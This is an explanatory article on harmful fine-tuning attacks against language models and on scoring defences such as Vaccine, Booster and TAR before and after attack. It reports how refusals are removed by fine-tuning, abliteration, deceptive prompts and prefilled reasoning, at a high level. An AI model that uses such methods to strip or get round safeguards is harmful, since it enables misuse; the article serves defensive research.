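# Does a Defence's Safety Before an Attack Predict Its Safety After Harmful Fine-Tuning?

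## Harmful fine-tuning and the two safety measurements

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that weakens a language model's safety behaviour through harmful examples in the training data. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences, which change a model or its training and are meant to keep the model safe even if someone later trains it on such examples. They can test a defended model as released or after a harmful fine-tuning attack, and the two results can differ.

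### How a model learns to refuse, and how it can unlearn it

A language model uses billions of numbers, called weights, to compute how probable each possible next word in a text is. A developer first sets the weights by training the model to predict a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text well but does not reliably refuse dangerous requests, so the developer trains it further on how to behave. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) named instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as the two most common methods at the time. In instruction tuning, the model learns from written requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it learns to produce the kind of answer that people rate highly. Safety training is the part of this further training that concerns dangerous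 requests, and its most visible result is refusal, in which the model declines to help.

Refusal therefore sits in the same weights as the model's grammar and its chemistry, and anything that changes the weights can change it.

Fine-tuning changes them on purpose. It is further training on a smaller dataset, usually to suit a model to some task. Write θ for the weights the model starts with, and suppose that the dataset holds requests u₁, u₂ and so on, each with a desired answer a₁, a₂ and so on. Fine-tuning then looks for the change in the weights, Δθ, that makes the desired answers as probable as possible:

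minimise over Δθ: − Σ log p(aᵢ | uᵢ ; θ + Δθ)

Nothing in this expression refers to safety. If the desired answers are helpful replies to dangerous requests, training makes those replies more likely and refusals less likely, even for dangerous requests that are not in the dataset. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as two simultaneous processes, in which the model fits its old safety examples less well and fits harmful answers better, including ones it has not seen. Qi and colleagues removed most of the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, with only ten examples and less than $0.20 in fees. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets weakens refusal, though to a lesser degree.

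The change Δθ need not affect every weight. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, count as fine-tuning both full fine-tuning, which updates all the parameters, and methods that save computation by updating only a few. The best known of these methods is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a LoRA of rank 16 trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, a saving that helps attackers as much as other users.

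Harmful fine-tuning differs from a jailbreak, which is a prompt worded to get past a model's refusals. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that a jailbreak acts only while the model is answering, whereas fine-tuning alters the weights. Fine-tuning therefore produces a different model from the one the developer tested, which a jailbreak does not.

### Two settings, and where a defence can act

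The first setting is a provider's fine-tuning service. The provider keeps its model on its own servers, trains it on a dataset that a user uploads, and hosts the result. In the threat model of Huang and colleagues, the user controls only the data, while the provider picks the training method and its settings. Some attackers upload harmful examples deliberately, but a customer who never inspected the data can do the same damage. The provider can screen uploads, but a moderation model that Huang and colleagues checked classified 7.71% of harmful examples as harmless.

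The second setting is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and change. It is much harder to defend. The attacker chooses the data, the training method, the number of steps and the number of attempts, and nobody else screens the data or sees the result. The attacker is limited by the attack budget, which consists of data, training steps, computing power and attempts.

Researchers sort defences by when they act, and *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for testing them, gives a plain version of the scheme. Alignment-stage defences act before the user's fine-tuning: the developer hardens the model during its original safety training so that later training cannot easily undo it. Fine-tuning-stage defences act while the user's training runs, for instance by filtering the data, mixing safety examples into it, or restricting which weights may move. Post-tuning defences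 look for damage afterwards and repair it. (Huang and colleagues list the filtering of the original training text as a stage of its own. Since the developer does that before release too, it can go with the first group here.)

One advantage of an alignment-stage defence, as *Antibody* (2026) points out, is that the developer has to apply it only once, before any customer arrives. Repair after training gives the provider more control over the model it finally serves, which is useful because other defences may hold only under certain training settings.

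Any protection for an open-weight model has to be in the weights at release, which leaves only the first kind of defence. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) explain in *TamperBench*, a benchmark that attacks many open-weight models and defences in the same way, that the second and third kinds require someone with central control over the fine-tuning. A person who fine-tunes a downloaded model has no reason to run the developer's data filter, and even less to apply the developer's repair afterwards.

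### Scoring safety

To score a model's safety, a tester sends it a list of harmful requests and grades the replies. The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of requests that the model declines. Another is the attack success rate, the share of requests for which the tester counts the attack as successful. If every reply without a refusal counts as a success, the attack success rate is one minus the refusal rate. Many early studies computed it that way, with a program that searched replies for stock apologies.

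The trouble is that a reply can avoid refusing and still be useless. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, took up an earlier claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4 43% of the time. When they tried to reproduce it, the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their own test, StrongREJECT, has 313 harmful requests and an automated judge, itself a language model, that gives each reply three ratings. One records whether the model refused (1 if it did, 0 if not). The other two run from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and cover how specific and how convincing the reply is. The score is

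(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A reply that refuses scores 0, whatever else it contains. A reply that doesn't refuse and is rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.625. Fluent but nonsensical replies score close to 0, which is appropriate because they don't help anyone.

Souly and colleagues checked the judge against people's ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase-matching, the older measure, overstated harm by 0.484 on average, while the StrongREJECT rubric overstated it by 0.012. Phrase-matching also tended to rank the jailbreak methods in the wrong order of strength. Its rank correlation with the human order was −0.394, compared with 0.846 for the rubric. Its error therefore varied between methods, because a constant overstatement would not have changed the order.

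An outside comparison, Mu's (2026) *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, broadly agrees. It ran six automated judges on the same human-labelled replies and placed StrongREJECT second, with 89.5% agreement on the first of two datasets. The judges differed enough to change a study's conclusions. On the second dataset, which leaves out plain refusals, human labellers agreed with the JailbreakBench judge on only 64.7% of the replies it called successful attacks. The paper is a single-author preprint using a moderate amount of English data, and the replies came from jailbreak prompts, not harmful fine-tuning. The results still bear on any comparison of a model before and after an attack, because refusals are easy to grade and Mu found the replies without them much harder. Since a safe model mostly refuses and a damaged one mostly doesn't, a poor judge is likely to err more on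 the second measurement than on the first, and subtracting one from the other will not cancel the error.

Papers also use different names for much the same property. Huang and colleagues found papers calling it "harmfulness score", "attack success rate" and "harmfulness classifier scores", and measuring it with methods that ranged from phrase-matching to a five-point rating by GPT-4. From here on, harmfulness score means a 0-to-1 measure of how far a model gives usable answers to harmful requests, where higher is worse.

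Some defences try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of relying on refusal, and researchers often test these defences with multiple-choice questions. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) has 3,668 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. To avoid publishing hazardous information, the benchmark tests knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms a component of it. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon. A high score is weaker evidence that the model could help, because it may be unable to put the pieces together. Guessing earns about 0.25 (25%), so a model that has lost all the relevant knowledge should score near that. A score far below 0.25 would be a sign that the model still has the answers and avoids them.

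### Scoring utility

Safety scores mean little without a measure of utility, which is how well the model does ordinary, harmless tasks. A model that answers every request with gibberish would be safe but useless. A common measure of utility is MMLU-Pro, an exam of 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines from law to physics. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced the exam as a harder successor to MMLU, with up to ten answer options per question instead of four. Scores on MMLU-Pro also depend less on how the prompt is worded. Rewording the prompt moved them by about 2%, compared with 4 to 5% on MMLU, which makes small losses of utility easier to detect.

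Measuring utility before the attack shows how much the defence reduced it, and measuring it again afterwards shows whether the attacker got a useful model. Heavy fine-tuning can leave a model that complies with every request but can't do anything useful. Hossain and colleagues accept an attack's result only if the model's MMLU-Pro score has fallen by no more than 10% of its original value, so a model that began at 40% must still score at least 36%. In the service setting, Huang and colleagues also require the fine-tuned model to do the customer's task about as well as it would have without the defence.

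### Four scores and one identity

A full comparison needs two models. One is the defended model. The other is the undefended control, the same starting model without the defence, which goes through the same attack and the same tests. Each has a harmfulness score before the attack and another after it:

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended control | U0 | U1 |
| Defended model | D0 | D1 |

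All four have to come from the same requests, judge and prompt format; otherwise, the differences between them are meaningless. Qi and colleagues kept the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's request) identical before and after fine-tuning. More generally, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends rerunning one stable set of tests after every round of fine-tuning.

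Three kinds of difference matter. The baseline gain, U0 − D0, is how much safer the defence makes the model as released. The post-attack gain, U1 − D1, is how much safer the defended model is once both models have been through the attack. Attack damage is the rise in one model's score, so it is U1 − U0 for the control and D1 − D0 for the defended model. Rearranging the four terms connects them:

(U1 − D1) − (U0 − D0) = (U1 − U0) − (D1 − D0)

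In words, the post-attack gain minus the baseline gain equals the control's attack damage minus the defended model's.

In an invented example, the control scores 0.30 before the attack and 0.80 after it, while the defended model scores 0.05 and 0.75. The baseline gain is 0.25, and the post-attack gain is 0.05. The attack did 0.50 of damage to the control and 0.70 to the defended model, and the difference of 0.20 equals the drop in the gain. The gain stays the same only if the attack damages both models equally. It grows if the defended model takes less damage than the control, and it can turn negative if the defended model takes much more.

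This arithmetic holds for any four numbers, so it cannot show which of these cases is typical, but it does help in choosing what to compare. Comparing baseline gain with attack damage across defences would be misleading, because D0 is subtracted in both. A model that starts very safe has more safety to lose, so the two quantities would tend to rise together even if D0 had no bearing on D1. The two gains have no score in common, so comparing them avoids this problem. Where several defences share one control, U0 and U1 are constants, and comparing the gains amounts to checking whether models with low D0 also have low D1.

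A defence that acts only during or after the user's fine-tuning leaves the released model unchanged, so D0 equals U0 and the baseline gain is always zero. This limits the comparison to defences that developers apply before release, which are also the only ones they can use for open-weight models. Even for these, the baseline gain can never exceed U0. Before the attack, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave replies of the worst grade to 1.8% of the harmful requests that Qi and colleagues sent it. On that measure, no defence could have shown a baseline gain above 0.018, and differences that small are hard to tell from noise.

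The question is then whether defences of this kind with a larger baseline gain, U0 − D0, also tend to have a larger post-attack gain, U1 − D1, when tested under the same attack.

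## What is hidden when only one measurement is reported

To learn whether a defence's safety before an attack predicts its safety afterwards, researchers have to test each model at both points. Hossain and colleagues observe that researchers often evaluate safety only on the original model, which can make its safeguards look stronger than they are. Reporting only post-attack safety hides how much safety the attack removed, and reporting only the drop hides how safe the model was before and after.

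This example uses invented numbers to show what is missed when only one measurement is reported. Three defences, A, B and C, start from the same model and go through the same attack as the undefended control.

| | Before the attack | After the attack | Baseline gain | Post-attack gain | Attack damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended control | 0.20 | 0.80 | – | – | 0.60 |
| Defence A | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
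| Defence B | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Defence C | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.60 |

Before the attack, A and C both score 0.02, while B is far behind them and hardly better than no defence at all. A developer who sees only these scores might well choose A. After the attack, A has lost almost all of its advantage, scoring 0.78 against the control's 0.80, while B does better at 0.45.

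Ranked by post-attack score, B is best, then C, then A, which is the right order for anyone who worries only about attackers. But A's score as released is a tenth of the control's, and the post-attack scores alone make it look worthless. They also can't support a claim that C makes fine-tuning less effective. C finishes 0.18 below the control, so an attacker does get less out of it, but it was already 0.18 below before the attack, which then did as much damage to C (0.60) as to the control.

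Attack damage is a seriously flawed measure of resistance because a model can do well on it by being harmful at release. It happens to rank the three defences here in the same order as the post-attack scores. But a fourth model that hardly ever refuses might score 0.76 before the attack and 0.80 after it. Its damage would be only 0.04, by far the lowest, because the attack had almost no refusals left to remove. A's damage of 0.76 is the highest, although A still ends with a slightly lower score than the control.

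### The verdict on C depends on the scale

C and the control suffer the same damage if we measure damage by subtraction, which treats a rise from 0.02 to 0.62 as equal to a rise from 0.20 to 0.80. Other ways of measuring damage are also reasonable.

Suppose for simplicity that the harmfulness score is the share of harmful requests that get a usable answer. The odds of a usable answer are then p / (1 − p), where p is the score. The attack moves the control's odds from 1 to 4 up to 4 to 1, a sixteenfold increase. It moves C's odds from 1 to 49 up to about 1.6 to 1, an eightyfold increase. Statisticians usually take the logarithm of the odds, so that multiplying becomes adding:

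damage in log-odds = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

Here p₀ is the score before the attack and p₁ is the score after it. The result is about 2.8 for the undefended control and 4.4 for C. On this scale, the attack damages C much more than the control, and C's lead over the control shrinks from 2.5 to 0.9.

Measured by the proportion of initial safety lost, the result reverses, and C resisted the attack better than the control did. The control's share of safe replies fell from 80% to 20%, a loss of three quarters, while C's fell from 98% to 38%, a loss of about 61%.

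So, depending on the calculation, the same four numbers show C to be equal to, worse than or better than no defence at resisting the attack. All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Subtraction gives how many more usable answers the attacker gets per hundred requests, which is probably what matters most for misuse. Log-odds are closer to a measure of how far the attack shifted the model's behaviour. The third calculation gives the share of the original safety that the attack destroyed.

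Log-odds also have a practical weakness because a few answers can change them greatly when a score is near zero. On a test with 313 requests, as many as StrongREJECT has, a score of 0.02 corresponds to about six usable answers. If the model had refused three of those six, C's damage in log-odds would rise from 4.4 to 5.1, while the subtracted damage would rise by only 0.01. If it had refused all six, the log-odds damage would be infinite.

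Some conclusions hold under any change of scale, as long as a higher score still means a more harmful model. On every such scale, B is the safest of the three after the attack, A and C are tied for safest before it, and each gain keeps the same sign. So when many defences share a control, readers can compare their order before the attack with their order after it without choosing a scale. Whether one defence's advantage "held up" or "shrank" does depend on the scale, so anyone who makes such a claim should name the scale they used.

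### Who meets the released model, and who meets the altered one

Pre-attack safety is worth measuring because it shows how a model behaves for people who use it as its developer released it, including anyone who uses a chatbot that a company has built on an unmodified open-weight model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports how the larger of its two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b, performed on OpenAI's harder set of test conversations. The model avoided unsafe output 96.7% of the time for sexual content involving minors, but only 69.2% of the time for non-violent illicit requests. A company building a public chatbot would want to know this before deciding where to add filters, and could not learn it by testing a copy that has lost its refusals.

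Pre-attack scores can also become uninformative when models all score near the maximum. On OpenAI's older and easier test set, gpt-oss-120b scored between 96.7% and 100% in every category. OpenAI says its recent models all do about as well, so the set no longer measures progress, and the company plans to stop publishing the results.

These scores apply only to the file the developer tested. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes joint guidance in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that someone may have modified or repackaged an open-weight model before an organisation receives it. The copy may lack the original safeguards but still do ordinary tasks just as well. The companies advise organisations to check a cryptographic signature first, because behavioural testing cannot establish which file they have.

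The argument for measuring post-attack safety starts from misuse. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) distinguish an average-case safety problem, in which an ordinary user removes safeguards by accident, from a worst-case security problem, in which the developer tries to stop every adversary from removing them. They focus on the second because, where a model could help cause critical harm, failing to stop adversarial misuse amounts to failing to prevent the harm. They add that a developer has to state which attackers a safeguard is meant to stop, and they compare this with the rating of safes. A TL-15 rating certifies only that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Similarly, a post-attack score holds only for one attack and one attack budget.

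Evidence suggests that altered models are not used only by a few determined experts. Once one person has altered a model and published it, others need no skill to use it. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), which reports on an investigation by the Financial Times, describes a free tool that removes refusals from open-weight models. The tool's creator said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models and had downloaded these 13 million times. These are his own figures, and the number of downloads is not the number of users. The tool also uses abliteration, which edits the weights directly, instead of fine-tuning.

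Some people conclude from this that the safeguards on open-weight models hardly matter. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls them "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. That goes too far if he means that pre-attack safety makes no difference to anyone. How much difference it makes depends on where the harmful requests go. Let s be the share of all harmful requests that people send to attacked copies. The average harmfulness score over all requests is then

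(1 − s) × D0 + s × D1

In the invented example, C gives a lower average than B when s is below about 0.48, and B is better above that. A is never better than C. This counts every harmful answer equally, which surely favours C too much, since people who seek out a model without refusals probably ask for worse things. If each harmful answer from an attacked copy does ten times as much harm, the break-even point falls to about 0.09. Nobody knows s for a real open-weight model, because its developer can't see what people do with their copies. Choosing between B and C therefore requires both scores and a guess about users, and a developer who publishes only one score has made that guess for everyone else.

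### How developers have used the two measurements

The most detailed public example of a post-attack test informing a release decision is OpenAI's own, for gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) begin *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* by criticising how developers of recent open-weight models had estimated possible harms. Those developers reported how often the model refused unsafe prompts, as in the 2024 reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3. Such tests covered only the released version, whereas a determined attacker would use a fine-tuned one.

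OpenAI therefore attacked gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. It assumed an adversary with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch. One attack trained the model to stop refusing. Others went further and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI ran these attacks on a near-final version of the model, not on the released weights.

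The attack on refusals succeeded easily. The refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on tests of general ability. What this meant for dangerous capability varied from test to test:

| Test | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on creating biological threats | 0.0, because the model refused to answer | Above the approximate expert baseline of 20% |
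| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Below the expert baseline of 54% | Still below it |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Below o3, an earlier OpenAI model | Slightly higher, within the margin of error, and still below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated computer networks, without hints | 0% | 0% |

The top row is the strongest evidence in the study against relying on tests of the released model. The model scored 0.0 because it declined to answer, but a reader who saw only that score might conclude that it knew nothing useful about biological threats. The bottom row also begins at zero, but there the model could not do the tasks. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals could not reveal any hidden skill, and the extra training added little. In these tests, a low score before the attack was a good guide to the score afterwards only when it came from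 inability rather than refusal.

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed OpenAI's methods and made six high-urgency recommendations. One was that OpenAI share refusal rates before and after the fine-tuning and state which failures came from refusal and which from lack of ability. OpenAI responded with results for a version of the model that it had trained only to stop refusing. These results help to separate the two causes, because any further gain in the fully trained version must come from something other than lost refusals.

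The study had no undefended control, so it did not test a defence in the sense of the A, B and C example. The nearest thing to a control was o4-mini, another OpenAI model with similar general ability. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of biology-related text in several of gpt-oss's training datasets, but had not done this for o4-mini. When Wallace and colleagues trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as one would expect from its general ability. The reduction seems to have achieved little, although the comparison is loose because the two models were built separately.

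OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the attacked model did not reach "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's rules treat a model as able to give novices meaningful help towards known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release. Outsiders can't fully check the advisory group's conclusion. METR reports that OpenAI published neither its internal thresholds for "High" capability in biology and chemistry nor the reasoning behind them. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over its published review. It made one material edit at OpenAI's request but says its conclusions did not change.

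OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already get from other open-weight models. It compared gpt-oss after harmful fine-tuning with rival models that it had not fine-tuned, using jailbreak prompts where the rivals refused. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates what the rivals could do after an attack. The comparison therefore overstates the risk that gpt-oss adds, so the flaw does not undermine their finding that the added risk was small. A harder problem, which they also raise, is that a series of releases could each add only a little risk but together make open-weight models dangerous. They recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well.

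At least one developer has since reported a similar test. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, released the open-weight model Inkling on July 15, 2026 (*Inkling Model Card*, 2026). The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal evaluations, tests by four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities. NVIDIA, which also hosts the model, mentions tests on versions with refusals suppressed. Thinking Machines Lab concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Because this conclusion is also about added risk, the warning about a series of small steps applies to it too.

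Once a model's weights are public, outsiders can measure its safety after an attack, whether or not the developer has. Anthropic did this with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from its Chinese competitor Zhipu AI. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that the released model refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models. Anthropic then abliterated it, editing the weights to suppress refusals instead of fine-tuning them. The altered model refused 6% of the time, and an altered smaller version refused 14% of the time. Anthropic also got past the unaltered model's refusals with a deceptive prompt, which worked 64% of the time, and by writing the start of the model's reasoning, which worked 92% of the time. A high refusal rate on plainly worded requests can therefore overstate a model's safety even against people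 who never change its weights.

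## Theory: why safety at release and safety after fine-tuning can differ

A larger baseline gain may not bring a larger post-attack gain, because a safety test before release examines a model at one setting of its weights, and harmful fine-tuning moves the weights to another. The survey by Huang and colleagues describes earlier research in which the released weights lie in a "safety basin", a region where the model stays safe, and harmful fine-tuning moves them out of it. Two models can be equally safe in the middle of their basins even if one basin is much wider than the other.

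### A starting level and a slope

L denotes the model's average loss on a fixed set of harmful answers to harmful requests. The loss on a token (a word or piece of a word) is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. A higher L means that the harmful answers are less likely, so higher is safer on this measure, unlike on the harmfulness score.

An attacker lowers L by gradient descent. The gradient g lists how fast L changes with each weight, and every training step moves the weights against it by ηg, where η is a small number called the learning rate. To a first approximation, one step has this effect:

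L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η‖g‖²

Here ‖g‖² is the squared norm of the gradient, the sum of the squares of its entries. If the gradient stays about the same over several small steps, and their learning rates add up to s, then

L(s) ≈ L0 − s‖g‖²

The two numbers that matter are L0, the model's starting level, and ‖g‖², the rate at which the attack lowers that level.

Suppose that model A has L0 = 4.0 and a squared norm of 2.0, while model B has L0 = 3.0 and a squared norm of 0.1. At release, A looks safer because it gives a typical token of a harmful answer a probability of about 1.8%, compared with 5.0% for B. But A's loss falls by 2.0 for each unit of s and B's by only 0.1, so A's lead of 1.0 is gone at s = 1.0 / 1.9, or about 0.53. At s = 1, A's loss is 2.0, a typical probability of 13.5%, while B's is 2.9, a typical probability of 5.5%.

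Could a tester guess the slope from how safely the model behaves? A simplified case suggests not. Suppose a model can only refuse or comply, let p be its probability of complying, and let m be the log-odds of refusing. Then L = −ln p, and the chain rule gives

‖g‖² = (1 − p)² ‖∇m‖²

(1 − p)² is about 0.90 for a model that complies 5% of the time and about 0.998 for one that complies 0.1% of the time, so the compliance rate a tester observes has almost no effect on the slope. Nearly all the difference in slope between two safe models comes from ‖∇m‖², which measures how easily a change in the weights turns refusal into compliance. Testers can't measure this by sending the model harmful requests.

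A developer could still estimate the slope before release by computing the gradient. The survey also mentions VISAGE, a metric for how well a model's safety withstands disturbances to its weights. So the argument is only against using the harmfulness score at release as a predictor, and other measurements made before an attack might work.

### Where the approximation fails

The gradient changes as the weights move, so the straight line is reliable only for small s. The next term in the expansion, for very small steps, is

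L(s) ≈ L0 − s‖g‖² + s² gᵀHg

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. If gᵀHg is negative, the loss falls faster and faster. Suppose it is −1 for model B and zero for A. At s = 1, B's loss is then 1.9 instead of 2.9, and A is the safer model after all. B was on a plateau with a cliff at the edge. The straight line also can't hold for ever, because a loss can't be negative and A's would reach zero at s = 2.

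The formula also assumes that the attacker trains on the same examples that the tester uses to measure L. If the examples differ, the slope becomes the inner product of the gradients on the two sets. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, show both signs of this product in an aligned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Training the model on harmful examples also lowered its loss on harmful examples it had never seen, while training it on SST2, a set of sentences labelled as positive or negative, slightly raised its loss on harmful examples. The same model's slope also depends on how the attacker trains, because many optimisers rescale the gradient separately for each weight and LoRA limits the directions in which the weights can move.

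L also differs from the harmfulness score, because it measures how likely the model is to produce particular written answers, and the model might give the same help in other words. A model can even have a very high harmful loss because it is useless, which would not make the defence successful. Booster found that simply maximising the harmful loss easily caused the model to collapse into repeating a single word, whatever the prompt.

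### What three defences optimise

Vaccine, Booster and TAR are alignment-stage defences, so they have to prepare the model for an attack before it happens. Below, f is the model's loss on harmful requests paired with safe answers, and h is its loss on harmful answers. A safe model should have a low f.

Vaccine is based on what fine-tuning does inside the model. A layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. If fine-tuning adds ΔW to the matrix, the output becomes Wx + ΔWx, so the rest of the model receives a representation shifted by ε = ΔWx. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, measured this shift on safety examples and found that it grew with the share of harmful data in the fine-tuning set. They train the model to give safe answers even under the worst shift of limited size:

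minimise over θ: max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of f(θ, ε)

Each training step takes two passes through the model. The first finds the shift that raises f fastest, and the second updates the weights with that shift in place.

In terms of level and slope, Vaccine works on the starting level. It trains the model to make safe answers likely at release and to keep them likely under shifts up to ρ, but not under larger ones. The formula doesn't include h because the method trains only on safe answers, so nothing directly limits how quickly an attacker can make harmful answers more likely. The evidence that the shift causes the loss of safety is also weak. Huang and colleagues saw the two grow together and present the causal link as a conjecture.

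Booster adds a penalty based on one simulated step of harmful fine-tuning:

minimise over θ: f(θ) + λ [h(θ) − h(θ − αg/‖g‖)]

Here g is the gradient of h, and α is the length of the step. The bracketed term is how much that step lowers the harmful loss. To first order, it is about α‖g‖, so Booster penalises the slope. The penalty would be about 1.41α for model A and 0.32α for model B, so B has the smaller penalty for any α.

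The formula doesn't fix the starting level of h, however, because adding a constant to h everywhere would leave the bracket unchanged. This is consistent with a result that the Booster paper calls "a strange phenomenon". Ordinary safety training raised the model's harmful loss from 1.582 to 3.920, while Booster raised it only to 1.736. During fine-tuning on data that was 10% harmful, the ordinary model's harmful loss started higher but fell steeply, and after 2,000 steps it was well below Booster's. This is the same crossing as in the example of A and B, but in real models. The formula allows a low starting value, but it doesn't explain why ordinary training raises the value so much more than Booster does.

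Each Booster update uses the difference between the harmful gradients before and after the simulated step to reduce the penalty. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, describe this difference as a measure of how quickly a harmful step lowers the loss. Strictly speaking, it measures how the gradient changes along the step, and moving the weights against it makes the slope smaller. The penalty doesn't cover what happens beyond that one step, including any steep drop further out. The harmful examples in the simulation also came from the same distribution as those in the attack, so the slope might be steeper for other kinds of harmful data.

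Since Vaccine and Booster act on different quantities, a developer can combine them. Akram and colleagues tried this and saw signs that the Vaccine component mainly reduced harmful content, while the Booster component mainly preserved refusals. They used only ten prompts and one run per configuration, so this is weak evidence at most.

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, aims directly at safety after an attack. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulate attacks of up to 64 training steps and optimise the weights that come out:

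minimise over θ: λ₁ · E[ℓ(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · r(θ)

E is the average over a set of simulated attacks, ℓ is low when the attacked model is safe, and r is low when the model keeps its ordinary abilities before the attack. For refusal, ℓ is low if the attacked model is still more likely to give a refusal than a harmful answer. For dangerous knowledge, ℓ is low if the attacked model's predictions on dangerous text are spread as evenly as possible over all tokens. Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the attacked model would take too much computation, so the method computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

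A simplified version of TAR, which the Booster paper uses for comparison, simulates a single attack step and maximises h(θ − αg), which is approximately h(θ) − α‖g‖². A model can score well by having a high h(θ), a small gradient g, or both. The length of the simulated attack, set by α, can change which model scores higher. With α = 0.1, model A scores 3.8 and model B scores 2.99, but with α = 1, A scores 2.0 and B scores 2.9. If the simulated attack is too short, the developer selects model A, which looks good at release but fails later.

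Tamirisa and colleagues met a similar problem in practice. When they defined ℓ so that training pushed up the attacker's loss, the loss exploded in the first few steps of the simulated attack but stayed low later. With the version of ℓ based on evenly spread predictions, the defence eventually held throughout the simulated attack. They wanted the attacker's loss to plateau at a high value, because a high starting value alone doesn't last. Lengthening the simulated attacks from 8 steps to 64 also made the plateau higher and longer.

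TAR has two parts, an initial safeguard that scrambles the model's internal representations of dangerous text and then the training against simulated attacks. The researchers tested what happens without each part, using multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, where guessing earns 25% and lower is safer:

| Version of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | Biosecurity, before attack | Biosecurity, average after attacks | Other subjects, before attack |
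|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| Initial safeguard only | 27.3% | 61.6% | 59.7% |
| Training against attacks only | 47.3% | 35.5% | 62.5% |
| Both parts (TAR) | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

The initial safeguard accounts for most of the safety before an attack and the adversarial training for most of it afterwards. If a developer could see only the scores before the attack, the initial safeguard alone would look slightly better than full TAR, and it would do less harm to other subjects. (The undefended model has the same score in both columns, so it looks as if nobody attacked it.)

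TAR doesn't protect against attacks that differ too much from the simulated ones. Its strength varied against LoRA-style methods and some unfamiliar learning rates. Adding one missing type of attack to the simulations cut the average score after attacks of that type from 58.7% to 29.7%, which suggests that developers can improve the defence if they know which attacks are missing. Longer attacks can also weaken the protection.

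### Refusals that leave the knowledge in place

A model can score well at release because it refuses or because it doesn't know the answer. Let r now be the share of harmful requests that it refuses, and k the share that it could answer usefully if it tried. If refusal and knowledge are unrelated across requests, then

harmfulness score ≈ (1 − r) × k

Suppose two models both refuse 98% of requests, but without refusals one could answer 90% of them and the other 20%. Their scores at release are 0.018 and 0.004, a difference of about four usable answers on a test with 313 requests. If an attack then cuts refusals to 5% in both models and teaches them nothing, the scores become 0.855 and 0.19. The score depends mostly on r at release and mostly on k after the attack. This happened to gpt-oss-120b on the long-form questions about biological threats.

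In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) argue that even defences built for open-weight models can suppress harmful answers while leaving the knowledge from pre-training intact, so attackers can reach it with or without fine-tuning.

A defence that doesn't lower k has to keep r high throughout the attack. The survey by Huang and colleagues describes two ways in which a defence could fully succeed. The model might learn the attacker's examples without becoming any more willing to answer other harmful requests, or it might be unable to learn them at all. Both depend on how the model responds to training, which a test of the released model doesn't examine.

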